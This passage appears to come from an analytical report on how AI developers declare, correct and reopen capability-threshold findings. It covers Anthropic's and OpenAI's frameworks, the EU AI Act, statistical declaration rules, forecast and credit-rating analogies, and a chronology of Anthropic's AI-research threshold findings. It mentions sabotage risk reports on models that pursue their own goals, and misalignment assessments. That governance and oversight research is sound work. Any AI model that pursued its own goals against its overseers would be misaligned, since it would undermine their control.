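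The threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons changed in version 3.3, in May 2026. A model now has to "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is the main barrier to developing such weapons. The test is whether a well-funded team could use the model for work that would otherwise require one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. A threshold that Anthropic added in 2025 described models that could substantially improve the abilities of moderately resourced state programmes. If a model made such a programme much faster but the programme still needed the specialist, the model could meet the 2025 threshold but not the current one.

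The new wording makes later comparisons easier because the suggested baseline stays fixed. Anthropic suggests judging what the team could "otherwise" do by imagining a world with only the best AI models of 2023. If the baseline were whatever models were already available, each release would raise it for the next, and a model could help a great deal in total while helping only slightly more than its predecessor.

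Companies can also change the duties attached to a threshold without changing the threshold itself. On 14 May 2025, eight days before it first used the ASL-3 standard, for the release of Claude Opus 4, Anthropic removed the standard's requirement to protect against sophisticated insiders. It argued that the relevant threats depended much more on large numbers of users getting past the model's safeguards than on a few employees able to steal the weights. Even if this argument is sound, the standard became less demanding but kept the same name. A record of declarations should therefore state which duties applied at the time.

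According to Axios, OpenAI is revising its framework because models are approaching or reaching its Critical thresholds and most of the document dates from 2023. The new version is not out yet. Revising it now makes sense, because the terms "many" and "all severity levels" became important only when models came close to meeting them. But if OpenAI clarifies these terms now, it will also be deciding how to rate current models. Even with no change in what either model can do, a strict definition of "all severity levels" would support its rating of GPT-5.6 Sol, and a strict definition of "many" could move Astra back to High.

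If OpenAI published ratings for both models under both wordings, readers could see whether the new text had changed either result. In the meantime, it could keep any safeguards that either wording required, and drop them only after explaining why the old threshold no longer marked a serious danger. Anthropic gave such an explanation in October 2024, when it turned its threshold for autonomous replication into a checkpoint for further testing after concluding that abilities at that level did not need the stronger safeguards.

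Changes in status also need a public entry that states the reason. On 10 November 2026, Anthropic stated in a share prospectus that it had met its AI research threshold, based on expected progress rather than what it had observed from current models. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. The prospectus also dropped a line from an earlier filing stating that Anthropic had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. A reader who compared the two filings would see a change of status. Because the change is based on expected progress, it does not correct the old measurements, but Anthropic did not specify in the prospectus which future models it meant or how much acceleration it expected.

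Anthropic had originally hoped that crossing a threshold would help persuade governments and other developers to act. They have less reason to act if, without a clear entry, they can't tell whether a new status reflects a more capable model, a forecast or a different definition.

### Who can reopen a decision

Correcting a declaration requires someone with both the evidence and the authority to reopen the case. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final decision on each Risk Report. Anthropic must publish an analysis, without waiting for the next report, when it releases a model that it judges significantly more capable than every model whose risks it has already analysed. It must also publish one within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment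 or automated research than any it has publicly analysed.

Both triggers concern a model that goes beyond those already covered. On a literal reading, neither applies if new evidence shows that Anthropic underestimated a model in its last report, or that a faulty test led it to overestimate one. The correction could then wait for the next report, up to six months later. A third trigger for evidence that would probably have changed an earlier determination would close this gap.

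Others at Anthropic can push for a declaration to be reconsidered. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the company's board, has been able to request an external review since April 2026. At least 200 employees see the unredacted reports, and staff can report suspected breaches of the policy. But an honest mistake in a capability judgement isn't necessarily a breach, so that reporting route may not apply.

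An outside reviewer can publish a disagreement but cannot change the result. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the AI research threshold. Anthropic's policy asks reviewers to set out such disagreements but doesn't require the company to reconsider its determination or reply by a certain date.

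OpenAI leaves more to its own discretion. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI's determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The post doesn't state what would oblige either body to reopen an old rating. The Red List is more open, since outsiders can petition IUCN against a listing if they argue from the Red List criteria and the supporting data.

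The European Union's AI Act gives the European Commission the power to classify models. The Act places extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and presumes that a model has the relevant capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Under Article 52, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting that condition or learning that it will. The provider can argue in the same notice that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model as having systemic risk on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel.

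A provider can ask the Commission to reassess such a designation six months or more after it was made. The request must give objective, detailed and new reasons that have arisen since the designation decision. If the Commission keeps the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again.

The waiting period makes sense if the provider claims that circumstances have changed, for instance because newer models have made its own less significant. It is less suitable if the Commission relied on a faulty benchmark and the provider discovers the fault a week later. Article 52 makes no exception for errors. The provider could challenge the decision in court, normally within two months, or try to persuade the Commission to correct itself sooner. IUCN's rule would let the provider report a factual error at any time, but would keep the six-month wait for claims that the risk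 has fallen.

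## Weighing late warnings against reversals

A developer can avoid reversals by requiring more evidence before it declares that a model has reached a capability level, but its successive models keep improving while it waits. To choose a rule, it has to decide how many months it will accept a warning being delayed to avoid one false declaration or one withdrawal.

### Four rules on the same six versions

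In the worked example, true capability over six versions is 42, 45, 48, 51, 54 and 57, and the threshold is 50. Each score has an independent error, typically of 5 points. The next table compares four rules for declaring that the threshold has been reached. Declarations are permanent, so the rules differ only in when the declaration is made.

| Rule | False declaration by version 3 | No declaration by version 4 | No declaration by version 6 |
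|---|---|---|---|
| One score of 50 or more | 47.9% | 21.9% | 0.4% |
| Two consecutive scores of 50 or more | 6.0% | 77.2% | 18.9% |
| Two of the last three at 50 or more | 7.6% | 70.8% | 10.5% |
| One score of 55 or more | 10.6% | 70.5% | 14.1% |

The figures for two consecutive crossings come from working forward one version at a time. After version 6 there is still no pair of crossings in two cases. Either version 6 falls short and there was no pair by version 5, or version 6 crosses, version 5 fell short and there was no pair by version 4. The chances of having no pair by versions 4 and 5 are 0.772 and 0.475, and versions 5 and 6 cross with chances of 0.788 and 0.919, so

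0.475 × 0.081 + 0.772 × 0.212 × 0.919 = 0.189

The two-of-three rule produces fewer false declarations by version 3 and fewer missed crossings by version 6 than the raised line does. The raised line depends on a single very high score, whereas the two-of-three rule combines evidence from two versions. The developer would have to move the raised line up to about 55.8 to cut its false declarations to 7.6%, and that line would then miss the crossing through version 6 about 20% of the time.

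This advantage depends on independent errors. If all six versions had the same error, the two-of-three rule would work exactly like a single line at 53. It would lead to a false declaration in 16% of cases and to no declaration by version 6 in 21%. For the line at 55, these figures would be 8% and 34%. Neither rule would be better on both measures, and the developer would only be choosing how high to set the line.

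By assumption, none of the four rules produces withdrawals. A developer that judged each version alone would make about 0.5 withdrawals on average over the six versions. This is the chance that one version crosses the threshold and the next doesn't, summed over the five pairs of neighbouring versions (0.046 + 0.104 + 0.145 + 0.123 + 0.064 = 0.48).

### Quickest change detection

Statisticians have studied a similar choice since the 1950s, mainly for factories that need to detect when a process goes wrong. In quickest change detection, measurements follow one probability distribution until an unknown moment and another afterwards. The aim is to raise an alarm as soon as possible after the change without raising too many alarms before it.

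E. S. Page proposed the best-known method, the cumulative-sum or CUSUM rule, in 1954. Each new measurement adds to a running total if it fits the "after" distribution better than the "before" distribution, and subtracts from it otherwise. The total resets to zero whenever it would become negative, so a long quiet period doesn't make a later change harder to notice. The alarm goes off when the total reaches a set limit.

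Suppose a developer expects scores to average 47 before the change and 53 after it, with the same normal error. The relative likelihood of the two depends only on how far the score is from the midpoint, so the rule becomes

new total = max(0, old total + score − 50)

The example's scores of 40, 51, 46, 54, 49 and 58 give totals of 0, 1, 0, 4, 3 and 11. If the limit is 7, the developer declares at version 6. Unlike the counting rules, this one gives a score of 58 much more weight than a score of 51.

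Gary Lorden formulated the problem precisely in 1971. As *Beyond boundaries* (2024) explains in a review of his work, he required the average time to a false alarm, if no change ever came, to be at least some chosen length γ. Among rules that meet this requirement, he looked for the one with the shortest expected delay in the worst case, when the change comes at the least favourable moment, after the least favourable measurements. He proved that Page's rule approaches the best possible delay as γ grows.

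George Moustakides later proved that if the measurements are independent, the rule is exactly optimal by Lorden's standard for any γ. *Bandwidth and Energy Efficient Decentralized Sequential Change Detection* (2012) treats this result as well known and discusses extensions to measurements taken continuously.

These are strong results, but they apply to long series of measurements. For large γ, the best achievable delay is roughly

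ln γ ÷ [(size of the change)² / (2 × standard error²)]

For a jump of 6 points, a standard error of 5 and one false alarm every 20 versions, this gives 3.0 / 0.72, or about four versions. For a jump of 3 points it gives about 17 versions. The approximation is crude for such a small γ, but it suggests that detecting a small jump could take longer than the model line lasts. An average time between false alarms is also of little use for a line that ends after six versions.

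The gradual rise in capability is a more basic problem. The theory assumes that something changes at the moment to be detected. In the example, capability rises by the same 3 points between every pair of successive versions, including versions 3 and 4, where it crosses the threshold the developer chose. Page's rule can remain optimal for some changes that build up gradually, as the 2012 paper shows, but the build-up still has to begin at the moment to be detected, and here it began long before the crossing.

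The example shows this effect. With a limit of 7, the cumulative-sum rule has a 5.7% chance of a false declaration by version 3 and a 13.9% chance of no declaration by version 6, both lower than when two consecutive crossings are required. With a limit of 6, the chances are about 8.3% and 10.5%. Compared with the limit of 6, the two-of-three rule does slightly better on false declarations and equally well on missed crossings, although it ignores how high the scores are. A different midpoint might improve the cumulative-sum rule, but the proofs no longer guarantee that it outperforms the alternatives.

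The theory's method is still useful. A developer can set the false alarm rate it will tolerate, then compare how late warnings come under different rules, using simulated model lines whose capabilities rise at a realistic pace.

### What a late declaration costs in capability

A delay of one version means little until the developer knows how much more capable the next version will be. If versions come every two months and the length of task that models can complete doubles every four months, each version multiplies task length by

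2^(2/4) = 1.4

If a declaration comes one version late, the model can therefore already handle tasks 1.4 times as long as the first model to cross the threshold could, and if it comes two versions late, twice as long. In the example, counting only up to version 6, the two-of-three rule leads to declarations that are 1.2 versions late on average, which corresponds to tasks about 1.5 times as long. Declaring at the first crossing is 0.3 versions late on average, which corresponds to tasks 1.1 times as long.

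Estimates of the doubling time vary. METR's January estimate, made before its March correction, was 89 days for models since 2024. For models since 2023, it found 131 days. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May, gave 4.2 months for tasks that models complete 80% of the time. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June, described a doubling "roughly every four months". A two-version delay means tasks 2.6 times as long if the doubling time is 89 days, or 1.9 times as long if it is 131 days.

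These factors measure capability, and danger may not rise in proportion to it. A model that can work for twice as long may be barely more useful to an attacker, or it may be able to complete an attack for the first time. The factors still show how far past the threshold a model might be when its safeguards take effect.

Faster progress also makes crossings easier to detect. METR's results have a standard error of roughly half a doubling, or two months of progress at the four-month pace. At that pace, each version would improve by about one standard error, or 5 points on the example's scale instead of 3. The developer would need fewer versions to be sure of a crossing, but capability would rise more with each version it waited for.

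### Putting a price on each error

To compare the rules in full, the developer can give each kind of error a price and choose the rule with the lowest expected cost:

expected cost = F × chance of a false declaration + D × average months of delay + R × average number of withdrawals

The developer assigns weight F to a false declaration, D to a month's delay, and R to a withdrawal, according to how bad it considers each. Only the ratios matter, so D can be set to 1 and F and R measured in months of delay. If F is 10, the developer considers one false declaration as bad as being ten months late.

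The next table applies this to the example, with a new version every two months. Each of versions 4 to 6 released without a declaration counts as two months of delay. As before, declarations are never reversed, so R doesn't matter yet.

| Rule | Average delay (months) | Cost if F = 2 | Cost if F = 10 | Cost if F = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One score of 50 or more | 0.5 | **1.5** | 5.3 | 14.9 |
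| Two of the last three | 2.4 | 2.5 | **3.1** | 4.6 |
| One score of 55 or more | 2.5 | 2.7 | 3.6 | 5.7 |
| Cumulative sum with a limit of 7 | 2.8 | 2.9 | 3.3 | **4.5** |
| Two consecutive | 2.9 | 3.0 | 3.5 | 4.7 |

Declaring at the first crossing does the least harm overall if a false declaration is less harmful than about 4.5 months of delay. The two-of-three rule is best if the harm is equivalent to between 4.5 and about 21 months of delay, and the cumulative-sum rule is best above that. The two-consecutive-crossings and raised-line rules are never the best of the five. The four slower rules result in similar total harm, so the main decision is whether to wait for stronger evidence at all.

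When declaring a capability level mainly means tightening security, F may well be below 4.5, and the developer should act on the first crossing. At OpenAI's Critical level, F could be much higher.

The harm from delay can change over time. If the harm from a month's delay is proportional to the length of task the model can do, leaving version 6 undeclared does twice as much harm per month as leaving version 4 undeclared. The point at which the developer should switch to the two-of-three rule then rises from 4.5 to about 5.7 months. Provisional safeguards lower the switching point because they remove much of the harm from a late formal finding. If they halve the harm from a month's delay, the switching point also halves.

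Whether a declaration should be permanent depends partly on how much harm a withdrawal does. In the example, a developer that declares at the first crossing and never withdraws has about 0.4 more months of unneeded safeguards than one that judges each version alone, but it avoids 0.9 months without needed safeguards and an average of 0.5 withdrawals. Never withdrawing is worthwhile even if withdrawals do no harm, unless a month of unneeded safeguards is at least about two and a half times as bad as a month of missing ones.

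The answer can change if progress stalls. Over six versions stuck at 48, the developer that never withdraws has unneeded safeguards in force for an average of 8.5 months. The developer that judges each version alone averages 4.1 months and 1.1 withdrawals. Never withdrawing is better only if each withdrawal does more harm than about 3.9 months of unneeded safeguards.

Neither case shows how much harm a withdrawal does. It creates some administrative work, but the usual worry is that people will stop believing a developer that changes its mind. Evidence on that comes from fields with many more public judgements to study.

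### Inconsistent snow forecasts

Weather forecasters face a similar choice when a new forecast contradicts the one they issued the day before. Updating the earlier forecast usually makes it more accurate but makes the forecasters look inconsistent. In October 2016, forecasters in Washington State warned of a destructive windstorm and didn't immediately downgrade the warning when the risk began to fall. The extreme winds never came, and critics called the forecast a gross exaggeration.

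*The Impact of Weather Forecast Inconsistency on User Trust* (Burgeno and Joslyn, 2020) measured the damage that inconsistency does to trust. In three experiments, 363, 162 and 158 psychology students advised schools on whether to close because of snow. They saw Monday and Tuesday forecasts of Wednesday's snowfall, made a decision, and then learned how much snow had fallen. They were to recommend closing if they expected 6 inches or more. They lost 2 points for every closure, and 6 points for staying open if that much snow fell. They also rated their trust in the forecasts on a six-point scale.

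The researchers varied whether Tuesday's forecast matched Monday's and whether it was right. The table gives the loss of trust in standard deviations.

| Experiment | Loss of trust from inconsistency | Loss of trust from inaccuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.79 |
| 2 | 0.34 | 0.69 |
| 3 | 0.61 | 0.79 |

Inaccuracy reduced trust more than inconsistency did in every experiment. In the first two, participants also placed significantly more trust in forecasts that changed and proved right than in forecasts that stayed the same and proved wrong. Burgeno and Joslyn concluded that forecasters should not sacrifice accuracy to appear consistent.

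The third experiment, which most closely resembles a reversed declaration, gives weaker support for that advice. It was the only one in which every inconsistent pair of forecasts fell on opposite sides of the 6-inch line, so the change always altered the recommended decision. Inconsistency did the most damage in that experiment, and trust in changed but correct forecasts (3.21) did not differ statistically significantly from trust in unchanged but wrong ones (3.11).

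A bigger obstacle to applying these results is that participants always found out how much snow had fallen. Nobody can check a capability declaration the next day, so outsiders may rely more on consistency because it is all they can see. The ratings participants gave before learning the outcome are a better guide in that respect. Inconsistency affected these ratings less, by 0.17, 0.24 and 0.39 standard deviations, which suggests that people don't necessarily punish a change more heavily when they can't yet check the forecast.

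Participants also learned from changes in the forecast. In the first experiment, an extra inch in Tuesday's forecast raised their own estimate by 0.83 inches, compared with 0.11 for an extra inch in Monday's, so they mostly treated Tuesday's forecast as a replacement for Monday's. In the second experiment, seeing the forecast change made them more cautious. When the latest forecast was 4 inches, they closed schools 23% of the time after a changed forecast and 9% after a consistent one.

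Later work found that inconsistency between forecasts even increased trust slightly. Burgeno and Joslyn (2023), in *The Impact of Forecast Inconsistency and Probabilistic Forecasts on Users’ Trust*, gave 398 students 130 pairs of forecasts based on records of a 2017 snowstorm. Each inch of difference between the two forecasts in a pair cut the odds of a lower trust rating by about 7%, while each inch of error raised those odds by about 15%. The half of participants who also saw the probability of 6 inches or more of snow trusted the forecasts more overall, and errors reduced their trust less.

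The two sets of experiments conflict, so R is hard to quantify. The size and direction of the changes varied much more in the later experiment, and fewer than a fifth of its inaccurate forecasts were on the wrong side of the 6-inch line. Both sets used students in low-stakes tasks. Burgeno and Joslyn also warned that people may be less tolerant of inconsistent advice than of inconsistent predictions, and a declaration that triggers duties resembles advice. Still, neither study suggests that a well-founded correction ruins trust, and the benefit of giving probabilities is a reason to publish a probability alongside a declaration.

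### Credit ratings that change late

Credit rating agencies, which grade borrowers from AAA downwards by how likely they are to default, have deliberately accepted delay to avoid reversals. Moody's has said that it changes a rating only "when it is unlikely to be reversed within a relatively short period of time". In *Avoiding the rating bounce*, Löffler (2002) simulated the effects of such a policy.

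In his model, a borrower's credit quality follows a random walk across 17 grades. A simple agency changes the rating whenever credit quality crosses a boundary. A cautious agency waits until the chance of credit quality moving back across the boundary within m years is below a limit p, which requires it to pass the boundary by an extra margin:

margin = √m × Φ⁻¹(1 − p)

For a 20% limit over one year, the margin is 0.84, almost the full width of a grade (0.91). The policy therefore blurs the difference between neighbouring grades. Löffler simulated 10,000 ten-year histories for each version of the policy and compared them with an agency that reviewed ratings only twice a year.

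| Policy | Ratings unchanged after a year | Median default risk just before a downgrade |
|---|---|---|
| Change at once | 35% | 1.04% |
| Reversal limit of 20% over six months | 55% | 1.30% |
| Reversal limit of 10% over one year | 87% | 2.41% |
| Review only twice a year | not given | 1.16% |

These borrowers started with a default risk of 0.94%. Avoiding reversals made ratings much more stable, but even the moderate policy let risk rise further before a downgrade than reviewing credit quality only every six months did.

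A developer could use the same kind of limit. Suppose it wants at most a 20% chance that the next version will score below 50, and expects capability to rise by 3 points. The difference between the two scores has a standard error of about 7.1 points, so with no other information it should declare at a score of

50 − 3 + 0.84 × 7.1 = 53

The rating agency in Löffler's model measures credit quality perfectly and worries that a real change will reverse, whereas the developer in this calculation worries mainly about noise in its measurements. Waiting lets the agency ignore a temporary decline in credit quality. Capability in a flagship line mostly rises, so a true crossing is less likely to reverse, and delay is less attractive.

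*The effects of rating through the cycle on rating stability* (Altman and Rijken, 2005) measured the effects in Standard & Poor's ratings of 1,629 borrowers from 1981 to 2001. Altman and Rijken first built a model that predicted ratings from company accounts and share prices. They then made the model's ratings harder to change until those ratings moved about as often as the real ones. The best match changed a rating only when it was out of line by more than 1.8 notches, the smallest steps on the scale, and then closed only 60% of the gap for upgrades and 70% for downgrades.

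Real ratings changed in 5.6% of quarters, compared with 27% for the model's ratings without the threshold and partial adjustment. The threshold and partial adjustment delayed downgrades by about 0.3 years, in addition to a delay of about 0.4 years because the agencies ignored short-term changes in risk.

This caution also made ratings worse at identifying which borrowers would default. On a scale where random ranking scores 0% and perfect ranking 100%, it lowered accuracy by 4 percentage points over a one-year horizon and 2 points over six years. Stability therefore did more harm to users who needed a prompt warning than to those with longer horizons. A developer deciding on security for this month's model is closer to the users who needed a prompt warning.

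Avoiding small changes can also lead to larger ones later. Kiff, Kisser and Schumacher found in *Rating Through-the-Cycle* that ratings designed to ignore temporary changes are more stable at first but prone to "cliff effects", or sudden large downgrades. Similarly, a developer that waits too long to declare that a threshold has been reached may have to do so when its models are already close to the next one.

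Whether customers want this stability is disputed. In 2002 Moody's considered changing ratings faster but kept its policy after investors, companies and regulators said they valued stable ratings. Yet Altman and Rijken cite a 1998 survey in which 70% of investors thought ratings should reflect recent changes in risk even if those changes would probably reverse within a year. An organisation that asks people about its own delays may not hear from those the delays harm most.

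The most direct estimate of what a reversal costs comes from Moody's share price. In *Can Market Discipline Work in the Case of Rating Agencies?*, Löffler (2011) examined 3,154 trading days. On 90 of them, Moody's reversed a rating change it had made in the previous three months, and its shares fell by an average of 0.41% after adjusting for market movements. If the reversals caused all of these falls, they cut the company's market value by about 31% over 12 years. About four-fifths of this estimated loss came from 26 days when Moody's reversed rating changes for major borrowers or made several reversals at once. Its shares fell by an average of 1.1% on those days.

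The total is uncertain because share prices are noisy, and a wider analysis of the weeks around the major reversals could neither confirm nor rule out a lasting loss. The result also concerns a company that sells its judgements, whereas an AI company earns its money from models, so its investors may care less about a corrected declaration, or even welcome one that lifts a restriction.

The pattern of penalties matters more here than their size. Löffler found that before the financial crisis that began in 2007, Moody's shares showed no clear fall when a borrower it had recently rated as safe defaulted. Investors seemed to punish the company for visibly reversing a rating but not for failing to warn them. A developer under the same pressure would set R too high and D too low, and so choose a slower rule than the public would want.

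## Determinations on AI research capability in 2025 and 2026

From May 2025 to 9 November 2026, Anthropic judged successive models to be below its threshold for AI research. On 10 November it told investors that it had met the threshold. Until February 2026 the threshold was AI R&D-4, defined as a model that could do the whole job of an entry-level researcher working remotely for the company. Anthropic then adopted its current threshold, which is met if a model can replace all of its research staff or if the rate of progress doubles.

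| Date | Subject | Threshold in force | Main evidence | Finding | Confidence expressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Entry-level researcher | Automated tests | Below | – |
| Nov 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Entry-level researcher | Automated tests and a survey of 18 staff | Below | Ruling out "increasingly difficult" |
| Feb 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Entry-level researcher | Survey of 16 staff | Below | "More tenuous than for any previous model" |
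| May and June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 | Current | Comparison with stronger models | No advance on the company's best models | – |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | Current | Abilities similar to Mythos 5 | Below | "Not close" to replacing staff |
| Aug 2026 | Models as of 15 July | Current | Speed-up "by less than a factor of 2" | Below | Fairly confident that other factors caused the 2025 speed-up |
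| 1 Sept 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.1 | Current | Acceleration in line with current trends | Below | – |
| 22 Sept 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Current | No sustained twofold speed-up due to AI | Below | "Far from" replacing staff |
| 9 Nov 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.2 | Current | Not close to replacing staff | Below | "Uncertain" |
| 10 Nov 2026 | Anthropic's overall rate of progress | Current, second route | Expected progress | Met | Still assessing the data |

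### Ruling out an entry-level researcher

Before Opus 4.5, Anthropic relied on automated tests to rule out AI R&D-4. One set contained scaled-down versions of its own research projects. A score below 0.6 was low enough to rule the threshold out, while a higher score only meant that the company had to look more closely. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Opus 4.5 and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 give these results:

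| Test | Line | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaled-down research projects | 0.6 | 0.604 | 0.6124 |
| Hard software problems solved, out of 45 | 22.5 | 21 | 21.24 |
| Speeding up a core routine for AI hardware, best run | 100× | 252× | 190×, or 427× with an experimental scaffold |
| Speeding up the training of a small language model | 4× | 16.5× | 34× |
| Writing a compiler, complex tests passed | 90% | 69.4% | 65.8% |

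Both models scored barely above the 0.6 threshold. Even if the standard error were only 0.02, a model with a true score of 0.604 would score below the threshold 42% of the time, and one with a true score of 0.6124 would score below it 27% of the time.

Opus 4.6 did worse than Opus 4.5 on the complex compiler tests. Its best speed-up on the hardware routine was also smaller until Anthropic tried an experimental scaffold, which more than doubled it. Anthropic estimates that an expert would need about 40 hours to achieve a 300-fold speed-up, so the scaffold determined whether Opus 4.6 could do a week's expert work on this task. Anthropic ran each test 30 times and usually reported the highest score, which is the cautious choice when ruling out a threshold.

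With most tests near their limits, Anthropic surveyed 18 of its staff about Opus 4.5. Most were heavy users of its programming tool Claude Code, and each spent more than two hours assessing the model. Anthropic had decided to conclude that the model had not reached the threshold if fewer than half thought it could completely automate a junior researcher's job and the median estimate of its productivity boost was below threefold. None thought it could, and the median estimate was twofold.

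For Opus 4.6, Anthropic surveyed 16 people from a wider range of roles and did not set a cutoff in advance. It asked whether three months of work on tools could turn the model into a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher. Eleven thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do the job. Several of the five who gave the latter two answers had answered other questions in ways that seemed inconsistent with this, so Anthropic contacted all five. Each either had an easier or different threshold in mind or became more pessimistic on reflection. Anthropic reported the result as 0 of 16.

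The check was reasonable, but Anthropic describes no similar check on the other eleven, so it could only lower the count. The original answers would have met the standard set for Opus 4.5, since five of 16 is fewer than half and the median productivity estimate was again a doubling. If Anthropic had kept that standard, its conclusion would not have depended on five people changing their answers.

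The average productivity gain that staff reported also fell, from 220% to 152%. Anthropic had sampled fewer enthusiasts this time, so the fall doesn't show that Opus 4.6 was less useful.

Anthropic placed Opus 4.6 in a "gray zone" and expected "with high probability" that models in the near future could cross the threshold. The blogger thezvi wrote in *Claude Opus 4.6* that Anthropic was right to release the model, but that its process was breaking down and was not on track to judge Opus 5 reliably.

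### The promise tied to Opus 4.5

If a model had reached AI R&D-4, Anthropic would have had to apply the ASL-3 security standard, which it already applied to its Opus models. It would also have had to write a case identifying the main risks from a model that pursues its own goals and explaining how the company had reduced them. When it released Opus 4.5, Anthropic promised to write "sabotage risk reports" that met this standard for all future frontier models that "clearly exceed" Opus 4.5's capabilities. This allowed it to comply with its policy without having to decide borderline cases. It published the report for Opus 4.6 on 10 February 2026.

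The promise works as a consistency rule because it replaces a fixed score with a fixed reference model. Comparing two versions on the same tasks is more precise than judging either against a line, because much of their error cancels. In the worked example, suppose version 3 is the reference, all versions share the 4-point error from the choice of tasks, and the developer averages ten runs of each. Comparing two versions then has a standard error of

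√(2 × 3² / 10) = 1.3 points

compared with 4.1 points for judging one version against the threshold. Version 4 is truly 3 points better than version 3 and 1 point above the threshold. It would outscore version 3 about 99% of the time, but score 50 or more only about 60% of the time.

A fixed reference also prevents small gains from accumulating unnoticed. Reversals become less likely as the gap between later models and the reference grows. Even with a single run of each version, the chance of outscoring version 3 rises from 76% for version 4 to 98% for version 6.

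The promise's weak point is the word "clearly", which Anthropic did not define. Opus 4.6 scored 68.8% on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-2, up from 37.6% for Opus 4.5. But it scored 80.8% on SWE-bench Verified, 0.1 points below Opus 4.5, and its score on the tool-use test MCP-Atlas fell from 62.3% to 59.5%. Anthropic treated the promise as covering Opus 4.6, but a company that wanted to avoid the work could have cited the two declines.

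Anthropic's wording of the promise varied. The Opus 4.6 system card first referred to "all future models exceeding" Opus 4.5. On 10 February the company added "frontier" to match the original, but left out "clearly". It used both words in a statement on its policy page that day. The promise would cover a cheap model that happened to beat Opus 4.5 if it omitted "frontier", and a trivial improvement if it omitted "clearly".

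The promise also settled only what Anthropic had to do, so readers of a sabotage risk report would learn how the company controlled the risk, but not whether the model could replace a researcher. Such a promise is practical only when the duty is fairly easy to meet. A company can write a report for every model better than Opus 4.5, but it would be unlikely to agree to halt development each time.

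Three months after Anthropic made the promise, version 3.0 of the policy largely made it part of the regular Risk Reports. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) assesses misalignment at length for models including Mythos 5 and an unreleased "Model 2". Anthropic has therefore continued the analysis, but its timing now depends mainly on the reporting schedule rather than on a comparison with Opus 4.5.

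### Findings under the current threshold

In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), Anthropic explained that it rewrote the policy because the old levels were ambiguous and because one company might be unable to provide the safeguards for the highest levels alone. After the rewrite, no new model had to pass or fail the entry-level test.

The next two findings in the table were again based on comparison with reference models. According to Anthropic's *System Cards* (2026) for Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5, neither model advanced the company's capability frontier. If a stronger model can't replace the research staff, a weaker one presumably can't either. The comparison is less useful for the other route, because the pace of research depends on every model the staff use, including unreleased ones.

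In July, Anthropic found that Opus 5 was comparable to Mythos 5 in AI research and did not cross either part of the threshold. In early September, Anthropic saw no break from current trends with Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 then reported that internal measures "do not show a sustained AI-attributable 2× acceleration" and that external testing was consistent with this.

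Read literally, that phrase is narrower than the policy. The policy requires only that automation plausibly explains a substantial part of a doubling, while the phrase could mean that AI alone must double the pace. The policy also counts a doubling that Anthropic expects, whereas the internal measures cover only progress that has already happened. The wording may just be a summary, but both differences soon mattered.

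### METR's estimate and the November declaration

METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives METR's main estimate, which is that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. A rough calculation from these figures gives about a 40% chance that the true figure was 2 or more. The evidence was therefore close to the threshold, much like a score of 49 in the worked example.

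METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, gives a best guess that about 80% of the speed-up came from AI, and a wider range of 1.3 to 3 for the speed-up itself. If AI accounts for 80% of the 0.9 increase over the old rate, AI alone raised the pace to about 1.7 times that rate. That would fall short of an "AI-attributable" doubling, but it would easily meet the policy's requirement that automation explain a substantial part. The dispute under the policy is then whether the total speed-up had reached a factor of 2.

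The August Risk Report put the acceleration below a factor of 2. According to Zinner, METR calculated that the figures in the private version implied 1.97 and thought the public version understated the acceleration. The report and METR can both be right, but no measurement of the pace of research is precise enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2. METR found it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

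Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. METR's earlier *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covered the February Risk Report, also drew partly on private evidence, including internal monitoring for signs of acceleration. With Opus 4.5, readers could at least compare the score of 0.604 with the 0.6 threshold.

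Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that explaining what drove the speed-up would reveal commercially sensitive information and help others go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions, including that AI was speeding up the company's research, but thought it hard to tell by how much. He promised a report on where Anthropic stood in relation to its policy.

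In its filings for investors, the company warned on 26 October that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had happened before, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Eight days later it determined that it had met the threshold, based on expected progress.

Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 the day before that declaration (NDTV Profit, *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2*, 2026). In the system card, the company wrote that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner argues that both findings can be true, because the system card assesses a single model while the declaration concerns where the company expects its research to go.

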